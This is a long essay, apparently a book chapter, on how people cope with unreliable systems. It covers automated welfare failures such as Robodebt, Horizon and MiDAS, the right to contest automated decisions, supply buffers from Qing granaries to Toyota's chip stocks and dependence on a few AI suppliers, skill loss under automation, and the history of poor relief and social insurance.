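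In their 2018 book *Administrative Burden*, the policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan explain why people do not claim their rights. People have to learn that a right exists, fill in the forms and find the proof, often while enduring stress or shame. Herd and Moynihan argue that politicians sometimes add such burdens on purpose, because this shrinks a programme without a vote to cut it. A 2019 study by the economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li measured the effect of such burdens. When the American government closed local Social Security offices, the number of people receiving disability benefits nearby fell by about 16 percent, although the rules for qualifying had not changed. The fall was larger among people with little education.

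### Robodebt

In the two decades after 1999, Australia, the Netherlands, Britain and the state of Michigan each ran a system that wrongly accused thousands of people of owing money or committing fraud. All four had working courts and rights of appeal, but they placed the burden of proof on the accused.

The Australian system became known as Robodebt. A royal commission reconstructed its history, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview. The welfare department had long compared what benefit recipients declared with what employers told the tax office. Staff used to pick about 20,000 of the worst mismatches a year and ask the recipient, and if necessary the employer, to explain them. In 2015 the government planned to review 866,857 mismatches with as little staff time as possible.

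Entitlement to benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but employers often gave the tax office only a total for the year. If the recipient didn't supply better evidence, the computer divided the total evenly. Suppose a student works for 13 fortnights at $1,000 and then claims benefits for 13 fortnights in which he earns nothing. The computer spreads his $13,000 over the whole year and concludes that he earned $500 in every fortnight. If the rules take back half of any earnings above $100, it calculates an overpayment of

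13 × 0.5 × ($500 − $100) = $2,600,

though he owes nothing. Robodebt could then add a 10 percent penalty.

The student had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In trials in 2015, only about 40 percent of people contacted the department, so it could expect to decide most cases by averaging. By late January 2017, 76 percent of the people reviewed by the online system had debts based on averaging.

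Every safeguard in the widow's example existed in Australia. The department's own lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The tribunal first ruled against a Robodebt in March 2017, The Canberra Times reports. The department corrected the cases it lost but went on averaging for everyone else. It never appealed to the tribunal's upper tier, whose rulings are public, so later claimants and the press could not easily learn of its losses. The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted to the commission that she had never read a key ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

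The Ombudsman opened an investigation while newspapers were reporting many complaints. Officials gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, they gave him the 2014 warning with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In his April 2017 report, he said that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers used the report to answer critics for the next two years.

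Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the tribunal, had criticised the scheme's legal basis in print, but the government avoided a court ruling on it for as long as it could. In May 2019, shortly before the Federal Court was due to hear one woman's challenge, the government reduced her debt to zero so that the court had nothing left to decide (University of Sydney, 2023). It tried this again with a second challenger, but her case continued because the government refused to pay interest on the money it had already taken from her. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the court declared that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

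That declaration came about three years after the first wave of press reports. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.75 billion. It paid a further A$112 million under a court settlement in 2022. A second settlement of A$475 million was approved in June 2026, but Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that individually assessed payments will not begin until mid-2028. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion. Some people took their own lives and could not be compensated.

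### The Netherlands, the Post Office and Michigan

The Dutch tax office paid parents childcare allowances in advance and checked their papers afterwards. If a parent could not document part of the cost, even a few hundred euros, the office often demanded the whole year's allowance back, which could amount to tens of thousands. From 2013, it used software to help choose whom to check. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the software had treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that the staff who reviewed the files it selected did not learn why it had selected them.

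Dutch parents could appeal, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The national ombudsman had criticised the office's treatment of more than two hundred families in 2017, and the office was slow to correct this. A lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and a few journalists kept pressing until a parliamentary inquiry found in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and paid each at least €30,000, more than €1.2 billion in all.

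In 1999 the British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon. Errors in its software made branches appear short of cash. The Post Office held the postmasters who ran the branches liable for shortfalls, and they could not inspect the system to prove it was at fault. Courts in England also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of cases itself, although it was also the supposed victim. Why Media counts more than 900 wrongful prosecutions between 1999 and 2015. An official inquiry concluded that bosses "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data was always accurate (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). The inquiry believes that thirteen people took their own lives (Newsio, 2025, *Post Office scandal inquiry lays bare a second injustice*).

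The magazine Computer Weekly published several postmasters' accounts in 2009. Ten years later, 555 postmasters, with money from a litigation funder, proved in the High Court that Horizon had caused shortfalls. They settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal and funding costs. Most of the convictions stood until a television drama in January 2024 caused a public outcry, and Parliament quashed them by statute that May. By 31 July 2026 the government and the Post Office had paid about £1.67 billion to more than 13,300 people, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The inquiry had not yet published the rest of its report, and Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* says that police are waiting for it before they recommend charges.

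Michigan's system, MiDAS, took over unemployment claims in October 2013. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread people's earnings evenly over weeks they had not worked. When it found a mismatch, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using after finding a job. It treated silence as an admission of fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. When officials reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings, they reversed 93 percent. The state falsely accused about 40,000 people in all through MiDAS. A trade union and lawyers for the unemployed sued in 2015, and the state stopped making findings by computer alone that year.

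| | Years in use before correction | What forced the correction | People harmed | Money paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 4 (2015–19) | Two court cases | 381,000 refunded | A$746m in refunds, A$112m in compensation |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 14 (2005–19) | A lawyer, two MPs, journalists | Over 40,000 parents | At least €30,000 each |
| Horizon | 20 (1999–2019) | A group claim, then a TV drama | Over 13,300 compensated | £1.67bn |
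| MiDAS | 2 (2013–15) | A lawsuit by a union and legal advocates | About 40,000 | About $21m in refunds, $20m settlement |

The totals for people harmed measure different things. Australia's prime minister, for example, has spoken of more than 500,000 victims of Robodebt (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* page), well above the number who received refunds.

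### Accountability sinks

The economist Dan Davies calls this kind of arrangement, in which nobody the injured person can reach has the power to change the decision, an *accountability sink*. An airline passenger whose flight is cancelled can shout at the gate staff, but they have no authority to put her on another airline, and the manager who wrote the policy never hears her. Companies gain because the staff absorb the anger and the policy stays in place. Reviewing Davies's book for Project Syndicate, DeLong praises the diagnosis but complains that Davies offers little idea of what to do about it.

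Robodebt had such a sink at every level. Compliance officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. Tribunal members could cancel individual debts but not stop the program that produced them. Ministers relied on the Ombudsman's report, and the Ombudsman had relied on what the department told him.

Appeals that settle one case at a time can help a bad rule survive. Suppose an office unlawfully demands $1,000 from each of 100,000 people, and 1 percent of them appeal and win. If it cancels only those debts, it gives up $1 million and can still collect $99 million. It loses little unless someone combines the cases. The lawsuits in Australia, Britain and Michigan succeeded partly because they combined cases or threatened to, and the Dutch journalists and MPs did something similar by showing that many families had the same problem. Each group also needed some luck, such as the postmasters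 finding a funder willing to risk money on their case.

Some people were to blame in Australia, though Davies's account can make it sound as if nobody is. The country's anti-corruption watchdog found that two former senior officials had engaged in corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department while it prepared the plan for cabinet and the other by misleading the Ombudsman, the Canberra Daily reports. It did not seek charges, because there was too little admissible evidence. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, make a similar point about AI in government, arguing that where responsibility disappears, someone designed the institution or its software in a way that let it disappear. They want every automated step to have a named person who answers for it and can check that the system works.

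The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal publish important first-tier welfare rulings, that public servants have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that departments open the rules behind automated decisions to independent experts. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the recommendations it counted, some only in principle. Less than a year later, in August 2024, the tribunal cast doubt on how the welfare department was recalculating another group of old debts. In October the department announced it would follow its own reading of the law.

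### Contesting decisions made by AI

European law gave people rights against automated decisions before most governments had capable AI. Since 2018 the EU's data protection regulation has restricted decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them, a person can usually demand that a human review the case and can contest the result. The EU's highest court has interpreted these rules broadly. In 2023 it ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. In 2025 it ruled that a woman refused a contract by a phone company was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the software had used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough.

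The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a high-risk system, such as one that assesses benefit claims, plays a part in a harmful decision. That right has little effect until the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, and the European Commission has proposed delaying those rules along with the stop-button requirement. In November 2025 it also proposed rewording the data protection rule so that companies could more easily justify automated decisions when making contracts. Britain had loosened its version earlier that year.

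A human reviewer may add little. The Dutch staff who checked the selected families didn't know why the software had chosen them. Caputo warns of *automation bias*, the habit of accepting what a machine recommends. He suggests watching how often reviewers overrule the machine and how long they take, since an official who never disagrees, or who approves files faster than anyone could read them, probably isn't checking them properly.

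Reasons are also less useful when a language model writes them. A clerk's letter to the widow reveals the wrong date because the clerk relied on that date. A model can write an equally clear letter that cites a plausible ground that had no effect on the outcome. Caputo would require officials to check each cited fact against the file and to test whether changing that fact changes the result in similar cases. People don't always know their own reasons either, and he hopes researchers will eventually be able to inspect a model's reasoning more directly than anyone can inspect an official's.

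His larger proposal would rebuild American administrative law around systems that outsiders can audit. American agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI and class 445 of them as high-impact. For any system it relies on to make rules or decide cases, each agency would keep a dossier recording what data the system uses, how often it errs and for whom, how the agency has tested it, and who is responsible for it. If an update substantially changed the results, for instance by raising the share of disability claims refused, the agency would have to announce and explain the change as it would an amendment to a rule. Judges would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if independent auditors had confirmed that the agency met set standards.

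The rule on updates might well have exposed Robodebt early, because the department told cabinet that its new approach would not change how it assessed income. The presumption in favour of audited systems is riskier. The Ombudsman's 2017 report was in effect an audit, but the department had misled the Ombudsman, so the report protected the scheme for more than two years. Caputo would still let people challenge a system by pointing to a specific flaw, but people who received Robodebt letters couldn't tell how the computer had arrived at the figure. To find a flaw, they would need a lawyer or an advocacy group with its own technical experts. Caputo also concedes that the plan fails if auditing costs rise as fast as the systems grow more complex.

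AI could lighten the burdens that Herd and Moynihan describe. A chatbot can explain a refusal in plain words, find the right form and draft the appeal in minutes, and many people who now give up might not. Tribunals would then need to decide far more cases. Australia's tribunal was already falling behind in the eleven months to May 2024, when it received 42,614 applications and finished 39,577. If appeals doubled and nothing else changed, its backlog would grow by more than 45,000 cases in a year.

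An appeal also requires a decision that the person knows about. The widow gets a letter, but a job applicant whom software has ranked 400th may hear nothing. Someone whose neighbourhood receives more police patrols because of a forecast has no refusal to appeal. Ombudsmen and auditors can investigate such systems without waiting for a complaint, if the office using them tells the truth about what the systems do.

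## Food stocks, spare parts and second suppliers

A tribunal can order an office to pay a pension, but it cannot end a drought or provide the materials a factory lacks. People who depend on a supply system they cannot predict can keep stocks, arrange a second supplier, or maintain the skills to do without it. A family with a month's rice at home can eat while the shops are empty, even if it does not know why they are. These *buffers* cost money every year but help only in bad years.

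### Granaries in Qing China

In the eighteenth century the Qing state kept grain in public granaries across China. Officials bought grain after the harvest, when it was cheap, and sold it below the market price in the hungry months before the next harvest. In a disaster they could lend it or give it away. *Coping with Poverty and Famine* (Wong, 2019) describes the granaries as one of the last lines of defence, behind efforts to grow more food and keep merchants' grain moving.

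Grain rots, so officials had to sell part of the stock each year, usually about 30 percent, and buy fresh grain. If prices stayed high after a poor harvest, the money from the spring sales would not buy enough to refill the store. Heavy buying also raised prices for everyone else. Partly for that reason, in 1748 the Qianlong emperor cut the national target from about 48 million *shi* to about 34 million (a *shi* is roughly 100 litres).

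Central government relief may also have weakened the granaries. Shiue (2004) found in *Local Granaries and Central Government Disaster Relief* that provinces that received central relief more often tended to store less grain. She attributes this to moral hazard, the problem Thornton foresaw in lending to reckless banks. But frequent disasters would have emptied the stores as well, so the pattern alone does not prove that local officials had grown careless.

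In 1743–44 officials fed drought victims around Beijing from public reserves, and the historian Pierre-Étienne Will credits them with preventing mass starvation. By the mid-1800s the granary system had largely collapsed. Drought struck northern China again in 1876. *North China famine, 1876-79* reports that the government gave up more than 18 million taels of silver in taxes, over a fifth of the treasury's yearly receipts, and sent over 5 million in direct aid. At least nine million people died. The second drought was longer and the state was poorer after years of civil war, so empty granaries explain only part of the difference.

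### Railways and relief works in India

Trade can serve as a second supplier. Officials in colonial India stored little grain and expected merchants to bring food to districts where the rains had failed. A famine rarely covered more than about a fifteenth of the country in any one year, so there was usually grain elsewhere, and the new railways made it cheap to move.

Burgess and Donaldson (2009), in *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?*, tested whether railways made famine less dependent on rainfall. They rated famine in each district for every year from 1875 to 1919, on a scale of 0 (a normal year) to 3 (severe famine), and compared the effect of rainfall before and after a railway reached the district. Before the railway, a dry year greatly raised the risk of famine. Afterwards the effect almost disappeared. The result held when they allowed for the possibility that the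 influence of rain was weakening steadily over time regardless of railways.

Their later paper, *Can Openness to Trade Reduce Income Volatility?* (2012), replaced the famine scores with registered death rates. These too hardly varied with local rainfall once a district had a railway. The paper also shows who gained. Suppose a drought halves a district's harvest, from 100 sacks of rice to 50. Without a railway, the price might double from 1 rupee a sack to 2. Farmers would still earn 100 rupees, but a labourer's wage would buy half as much rice. With a railway, the price stays near 1 rupee, so farmers earn only about 50 rupees, but a labourer who has work can still afford rice. Across the districts, the steadier prices outweighed the less steady earnings.

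Critics at the time said the railways carried food away from hungry people. Sweeney's *Indian Railways and Famine 1875-1914* collects evidence for this from the Central Provinces. The district of Sambalpur exported more food than it imported during a famine. Wheat exports by rail from Sagar rose from 40,000 maunds (about 1,500 tonnes) to 758,000 in the decade to 1897. A witness told the famine commission of 1898 that villages had lost the grain stores that had protected them against shortages. Merchants sent grain where it fetched the best price, and British buyers could pay more than starving labourers.

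Both accounts can be right. Burgess and Donaldson measured how much a district's outcomes depended on its own rain. If a railway raised prices in a district with good rain because grain was leaving for a dry one, their measure would not count that as harm. Spreading a local shortage over many districts can save lives, but it does much less when drought covers a large part of the country, as it did in 1899–1900. Burgess and Donaldson also point out that railways carried migrants and official relief, so the grain trade may not explain all of the benefit.

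Railways also did nothing for people who had no money, and drought deprived labourers of wages as well as food. After the famine of 1876–78, the government drew up Famine Codes, beginning with a provisional one in 1883. The codes listed warning signs, such as soaring prices and people leaving their villages, and set out how officials should respond. The main remedy was public works, in which people built roads, canals and railways for a subsistence wage, as Jha describes in *Doing 'coolie' work in a 'gentlemanly' way*. Because the pay was so low, people with any better choice stayed away, and officials did not have to judge who was starving. This was a harsh test of need, and Shahid, in *Famine Relief and Popular Action During Late Nineteenth Century*, argues that the works guaranteed neither wages nor food, and the labourers protested.

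Three famines in India between 1876 and 1900 killed 13 to 16 million people, and two of them came after the Famine Codes. Most observers date India's last peacetime famine to 1906, 45 years after the colonial government first officially declared one. The Bengal famine of 1943 came when war had disrupted rice imports and rail traffic. Roy (2016), in *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?*, attributes the end of peacetime famines largely to better statistics and forecasting. But railways, relief and information all improved over the same decades, so it is hard to separate their effects.

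Poor Indians paid for much of this protection. In 1878 the government created a famine insurance fund and raised the money from peasants. By 1885 the minister responsible for India was using it to pay interest and dividends to investors in two railway companies. By 1876 the British had spent £160 million on Indian railways but only £20 million on irrigation, which would have protected crops from drought.

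### How one damaged factory stops another

Manufacturers often keep far smaller reserves than granaries did. Toyota became famous for *just-in-time* production, in which parts arrive shortly before workers need them. This saves storage and exposes faults quickly, but a problem at a supplier can soon stop the customer's assembly line.

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 off northeastern Japan let economists measure how far such disruption spreads. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 percent of the country's output. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a credit-reporting agency's records of the suppliers and customers of 750,237 Japanese firms. About 21,000 of these firms were in the disaster area, and the study compared the sales of firms one or more supply links away from them with the sales of firms further removed.

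| Firms' link to the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Bought from a firm there | 3.8 |
| Sold to a firm there | 3.1 |
| Bought from a customer of a firm there | 2.8 |
| Sold to a supplier of a firm there | 2.1 |

The sales growth of firms inside the disaster area fell by 3.3 percentage points compared with the rest of the country, so sales growth fell about as much for the customers of stricken firms as for the stricken firms. Using a model of the whole economy, Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster cut Japan's growth the following year by 0.47 percentage points. They estimate that the loss would have been 0.21 points without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of Japan.

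The earthquake was a single event, and it also caused power shortages well outside the disaster area. Barrot and Sauvagnat's *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (2016) covers 41 American disasters between 1978 and 2013 that each did more than $1 billion of damage. It leaves out customers within 300 miles of the supplier, since the same disaster might have hit both. When a disaster struck a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. Firms that had bought from that supplier only in other years showed no effect, so something else about the disasters is unlikely to explain the drop.

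Each dollar of sales that a supplier lost cost its customers $2.40. But customers suffered only when the supplier made something hard to replace. The economists judged this by the supplier's patents and research spending, and by whether its industry made standardised goods. A firm can buy ordinary screws elsewhere the next day. Buffers are therefore most valuable for specialised parts, for which a second supplier is hardest to find.

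### Toyota after the earthquake

In 2011 Toyota needed three weeks to find out which of its suppliers were damaged, according to S&T Office Tokyo's *Toyota looks to develop ways to disaster-proof its supply chains*. It cut its planned output by 760,000 vehicles, though it later made up much of the loss. A Toyota executive said the company's grip on its supply chain had been an "illusion" (SCDigest, *Toyota Taking Massive Effort to Reduce Its Supply Chain Risk in Japan*, 2012).

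Toyota then built a database called Rescue, which maps its suppliers and their suppliers. According to Gardner Web, it covers 13,000 suppliers and some 30,000 plants, in places down to the tenth tier. Toyota's head of procurement told investors that the company could now locate a problem in 12 hours instead of two weeks (Fortune, 2021). After an earthquake in June 2019, the company confirmed within half a day that its parts supply was undamaged (The Japan Times, 2019).

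Toyota also drew up a list of 500 priority items and required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips. Reuters reporter Norihiko Shirouzu writes in *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down* that Toyota, which demands price cuts from its suppliers every year, let them keep part of those savings to cover the cost of the stock. Toyota also had engineers who understood chips, because it had opened its own chip plant in 1989. They disliked "black boxes", parts that only the supplier understands. Some worried that Toyota was losing its knowledge of chips after it transferred the plant in 2019 to Denso, a supplier in its group.

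A global chip shortage began to stop car factories in early 2021. Most carmakers had cut their chip orders during the pandemic, and electronics makers had taken the capacity. BloombergQuint points out that the trouble started several tiers below the suppliers carmakers usually dealt with. Volkswagen, General Motors and Ford slowed production, while Toyota increased it. That year Toyota sold more cars in the United States than General Motors, which had led the market since 1931 (Barrett, 2022, *How Toyota's unorthodox supply-chain model helped it top General Motors*).

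The advantage lasted until the summer. In September 2021 Toyota made 512,765 vehicles instead of the planned 900,000, because a wave of Covid in Southeast Asia had closed parts factories while chips were still short (The Japan Times, 2021). In the first five months of 2022 its output was 9.7 percent below target on average (The Japan Times, 2022). The stock had protected Toyota for more than half a year, but the shortage lasted longer. In 1997 a fire at a single brake-valve plant had halted most of Toyota's Japanese production, and it took the company another 24 years to show that it could withstand even the start of a major shortage.

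The recovery from that fire shows how skill can replace stock. The plant belonged to Aisin, which made nearly all of Toyota's brake valves. Within days, dozens of other firms were making them from Aisin's drawings. Fujimoto (2019), in *Conclusion and Practical Implications*, explains that a customer's stock has to last until the supplier has recovered and delivered its first new batch. If recovery takes 21 days and the new batch another 7, the customer needs 28 days' stock. If practice cuts recovery to 10 days, the customer needs 17. Fujimoto therefore advises firms to build the ability to recover first and add stock second, since large stocks make a firm less competitive.

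### Two suppliers with one weakness

A second supplier protects the buyer only if the two do not fail together. Suppose each of two suppliers fails to deliver 5 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or 0.25 percent of the time, which is about one day a year.

Now suppose that both buy a chemical from the same small firm, which fails 4 percent of the time. Neither can deliver without it. For each supplier still to fail 5 percent of the time overall, its own troubles must stop it on about 1 percent of the remaining days. Both then fail

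0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04,

or about 4 percent of the time, roughly fifteen days a year. The buyer cannot detect this from either supplier's record, since each still fails 5 percent of the time. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*, the failure of several apparently separate safeguards or suppliers through one shared weakness.

Fujimoto calls this kind of chain "diamond-shaped" because it widens below the carmaker and then narrows to a single firm. Such chains are more likely when demand is low and equipment is expensive, since there may be only enough business for one specialised plant. After 2011 Toyota found that some of the suppliers it had lost were the only makers of their parts, and it keeps its database partly to find such firms. Some suppliers did not want to disclose whom they bought from, because the customer might buy directly from the source.

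### Governments and firms after 2020

Shortages of masks, medicines and chips during the pandemic persuaded many governments to pay for buffers. In 2022 the United States set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories. The EU decided in 2024 that by 2030 it should get no more than 65 percent of any strategic raw material from a single non-EU country. Many companies increased their stocks and looked for suppliers outside China.

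Two disputes tested these measures in 2025. In April China began to require licences for exports of several rare earth metals and the magnets that contain them. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it ran short of magnets. Japan had more reason than most countries to prepare, because China had cut off its rare earths in 2010. Japan had since financed an Australian producer and reduced China's share of its imports from about 90 percent to about 60. Suzuki still had to halt production of a small car, because Japan depended almost entirely on China for some of the heavier rare earths.

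In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of cheap chips used throughout cars. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in China. Nexperia looked like a European supplier because it made much of its silicon in Hamburg, but it sent about 70 percent of its products to China for packaging. Honda stopped a factory in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. Other firms made nearly identical chips, but a carmaker has to test and approve a replacement before using it, which can take months. This made a cheap standard part as hard to replace as the specialised ones in Barrot and Sauvagnat's study. Four years after the chip shortage, some carmakers still had neither an approved alternative nor enough stock to last until they approved one.

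Oil importers had a more established buffer. Since the embargo of 1973–74, members of the International Energy Agency have had to hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. In March 2026, after war with Iran had choked off tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, they agreed to release 400 million barrels, the largest release in the agency's history. The strait normally carries about 20 million barrels a day, so the release could soften the shock but would replace the full flow for only about 20 days. Much fertiliser also travels through the strait, but importers had no comparable international reserve of it.

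### What a stock costs in quiet years

A calculation shows why firms let buffers shrink. A factory that uses 1,000 chips a day at $5 each would spend $300,000 on 60 days' stock. Interest, storage and waste would cost 20 percent of that each year, or $60,000. A shortage that stopped the factory for 30 days, at $100,000 a day, would cost $3 million. The stock is therefore worth keeping only if the yearly chance of such a shortage is above 2 percent.

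If the chance is really 4 percent, the stock is worth twice what it costs, but a manager who stays for five years has an 82 percent chance (0.96^5) of never needing it. If she sells it, she frees $300,000 and saves $60,000 a year, and she will probably have left before the stock is needed.

Governments face the same temptation. After a bird flu scare, California spent over $200 million on mobile hospitals and medical supplies, including 50 million respirator masks. In 2011, during a budget crisis, it stopped paying for their upkeep, which cost less than $6 million a year. The Los Angeles Times reported this in March 2020, when hospitals could not find masks. Buying supplies in a panic cost far more. Britain's health department spent about £12 billion on protective equipment in the first year of the pandemic and wrote off £8.7 billion of it because prices had fallen or the goods were unusable.

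Legal obligations can help preserve a stock through years without a crisis. The oil reserves have lasted half a century partly because a treaty sets the minimum. Finland, which kept its Cold War stores when other countries emptied theirs, was able to send masks, some of them years old, to its hospitals in March 2020.

### Depending on a few AI models

Businesses that build on AI have few suppliers to choose from. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' paid use of language models through programming interfaces. A customer can sign up with two of them and switch automatically when one fails, but the two may share a weakness. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude unavailable to many users for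 hours. Most AI developers also depend on the same few makers of advanced chips.

Models can also fail together less visibly, by making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, far more often than by chance. A bank that uses a second model to check the first would therefore catch fewer errors than it expects.

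An AI model that users can download and run on their own machines is the nearest equivalent to a grain store. No supplier can withdraw it, though it may be weaker than the best commercial models, and users need computers and staff to run it. Since January 2025, EU rules have required banks and insurers to plan how they would leave an IT supplier that supports a critical function. In November 2025, regulators named the first 19 suppliers they would oversee directly. The list included Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

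A written plan may not be enough. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, which ran blood tests for several large London hospitals. Staff went back to paper, which was much slower, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. Doctors could not match patients' blood quickly, so they used type O, which is safe for almost everyone. Like older buffers, the stock of type O worked without the missing information, in this case the patient's blood type, but by late July the national stock was running low.

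Skill is harder to keep in reserve than grain because nobody can count it. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. They could still handle the controls fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out what to do next. Passively monitoring the automation seems to have preserved the pilots' manual skills better than their mental ones.

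A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 percent of the time before the clinics adopted it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and the doctors were also handling more patients by then, so tiredness may explain some of the fall.

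In a randomised trial also published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave almost a thousand Turkish secondary school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than students without one, but scored 17 percent lower in the exam that followed, when they had to work alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. This may matter more to employers than experienced staff getting rusty, because a surgeon or accountant who once learned the work can practise again, while a trainee who was always given the answer may have no skill to recover.

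Some organisations pay to keep skills they rarely use. Airline pilots rehearse failures in simulators, and in 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching students to navigate by the stars in case satellite signals fail. Brunnermeier's separate market for human traders would do something similar for finance. A hospital could have its doctors read a fixed share of scans without AI and compare their results over time. Whenever the AI was better than the doctors, those scans would be read less accurately, and some patients would be harmed as a result.

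## Accident compensation, poor relief and social insurance

Stocked warehouses and practised staff prevent some losses. When others occur, a society can share the cost without changing the system that caused them. It can pay injured workers from a fund that employers pay into, or tax property to feed people without work. It can also run *social insurance*, in which people contribute while they work and draw benefits when they are unemployed, sick or old. These schemes pay out every week, unlike a deposit guarantee, which works best when nobody claims on it. The people who run them need to know that a mill's workers have lost their wages, but not why the mill closed.

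### Who paid for early industrial growth

British workers received little of the early gains from industry. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) cites the standard estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (what wages could buy) rose by 12 percent. Over the next sixty years real wages grew faster, rising by 123 percent while output per worker rose by 90 percent. Friedrich Engels published his account of the workers' poverty in 1845, when it was starting to ease.

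Allen's explanation is that new technology made machinery and factories more valuable, so profits rose from about a fifth of national income to over two fifths. Owners saved much of that money and used it to build more factories. Wages began to rise along with output only when owners had built enough to make full use of the new technology. If he is right, investment ended the pause and social reformers deserve little of the credit. Such a pause may also happen again, since Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, identifies a second one in Britain and the United States after 1970, when average wages were flat and inequality grew.

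Some economic historians doubt that employers took a larger share of income. Gregory Clark thinks that wages grew faster and output more slowly than in the standard estimates, though Allen finds his figures unconvincing. Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that what workers could buy lagged behind output but finds that labour's share of income changed little. Both can be true if the price of what workers make falls relative to the price of what they buy. For example, a weaver might make 10 yards of cloth a week, which sells for 2 shillings a yard, and receive half the proceeds, or 10 shillings. If her output doubles, the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same, her half is still 10 shillings, which buys twice as much cloth but no more bread.

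Historians disagree about health as well as pay. In 1998 Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that people born in Britain's largest towns in the 1830s and 1840s could expect to live 29 or 30 years, against about 40 in the country as a whole. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, points out that their figure for the 1830s comes from Glasgow alone, and the one for the 1840s from Liverpool and Manchester. She agrees that deaths among young children rose, but says they rose in villages too and stayed high until about 1870. She suspects the main cause was a more dangerous strain of scarlet fever. Szreter and Mooney disputed this, and Davenport (2021) stood by it in *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends*. Nobody disputes that large towns were deadlier than the countryside, so people who moved there for work took a risk that nobody insured them against.

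### Polanyi's double movement

The best-known theory of how people respond to such losses comes from Karl Polanyi, a Hungarian economic historian, in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He argued that a market economy has to treat labour, land and money as ordinary goods, although nobody makes them for sale. A merchant can store cloth until its price recovers, but a labourer cannot store his labour, and he starves if wages fall too far. So as markets spread, the people they threaten press for protection, such as factory laws, trade unions, tariffs and social insurance. Polanyi called the spread of markets and the reaction against it a *double movement*. He thought the reaction could also be harmful, and counted fascism as one of its forms.

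Critics have attacked both Polanyi's history and his logic. The economic historians Santhi Hejeebu and Deirdre McCloskey objected in 1999 that England had markets in land and labour centuries earlier than he claimed. He also relied heavily on Speenhamland, a village where Berkshire magistrates decided in 1795 to top up low wages according to the price of bread. He believed that such top-ups had let employers cut wages and had demoralised the poor. Block and Somers, in *In the Shadow of Speenhamland*, conclude from forty years of research that the policy could not have had the effects blamed on it.

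A more basic difficulty is that the theory predicts a demand for protection but not when that demand will succeed, or whether the result will help the people who were harmed. Success depends partly on how much power those people have, including whether they can vote. The theory is also hard to refute, because it counts both old-age pensions and dictatorships as expected reactions.

### Poor relief and riots

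The Poor Law of 1601 required every parish in England to tax property to support its poor, long before the country had factories. In 1797 Sir Frederick Eden, who had surveyed the system, reported complaints that a wool-spinner with a machine could do ten times the work of one without. He thought poor relief could soften the harm to people whom machines displaced, and that a country that refused the machines would stagnate.

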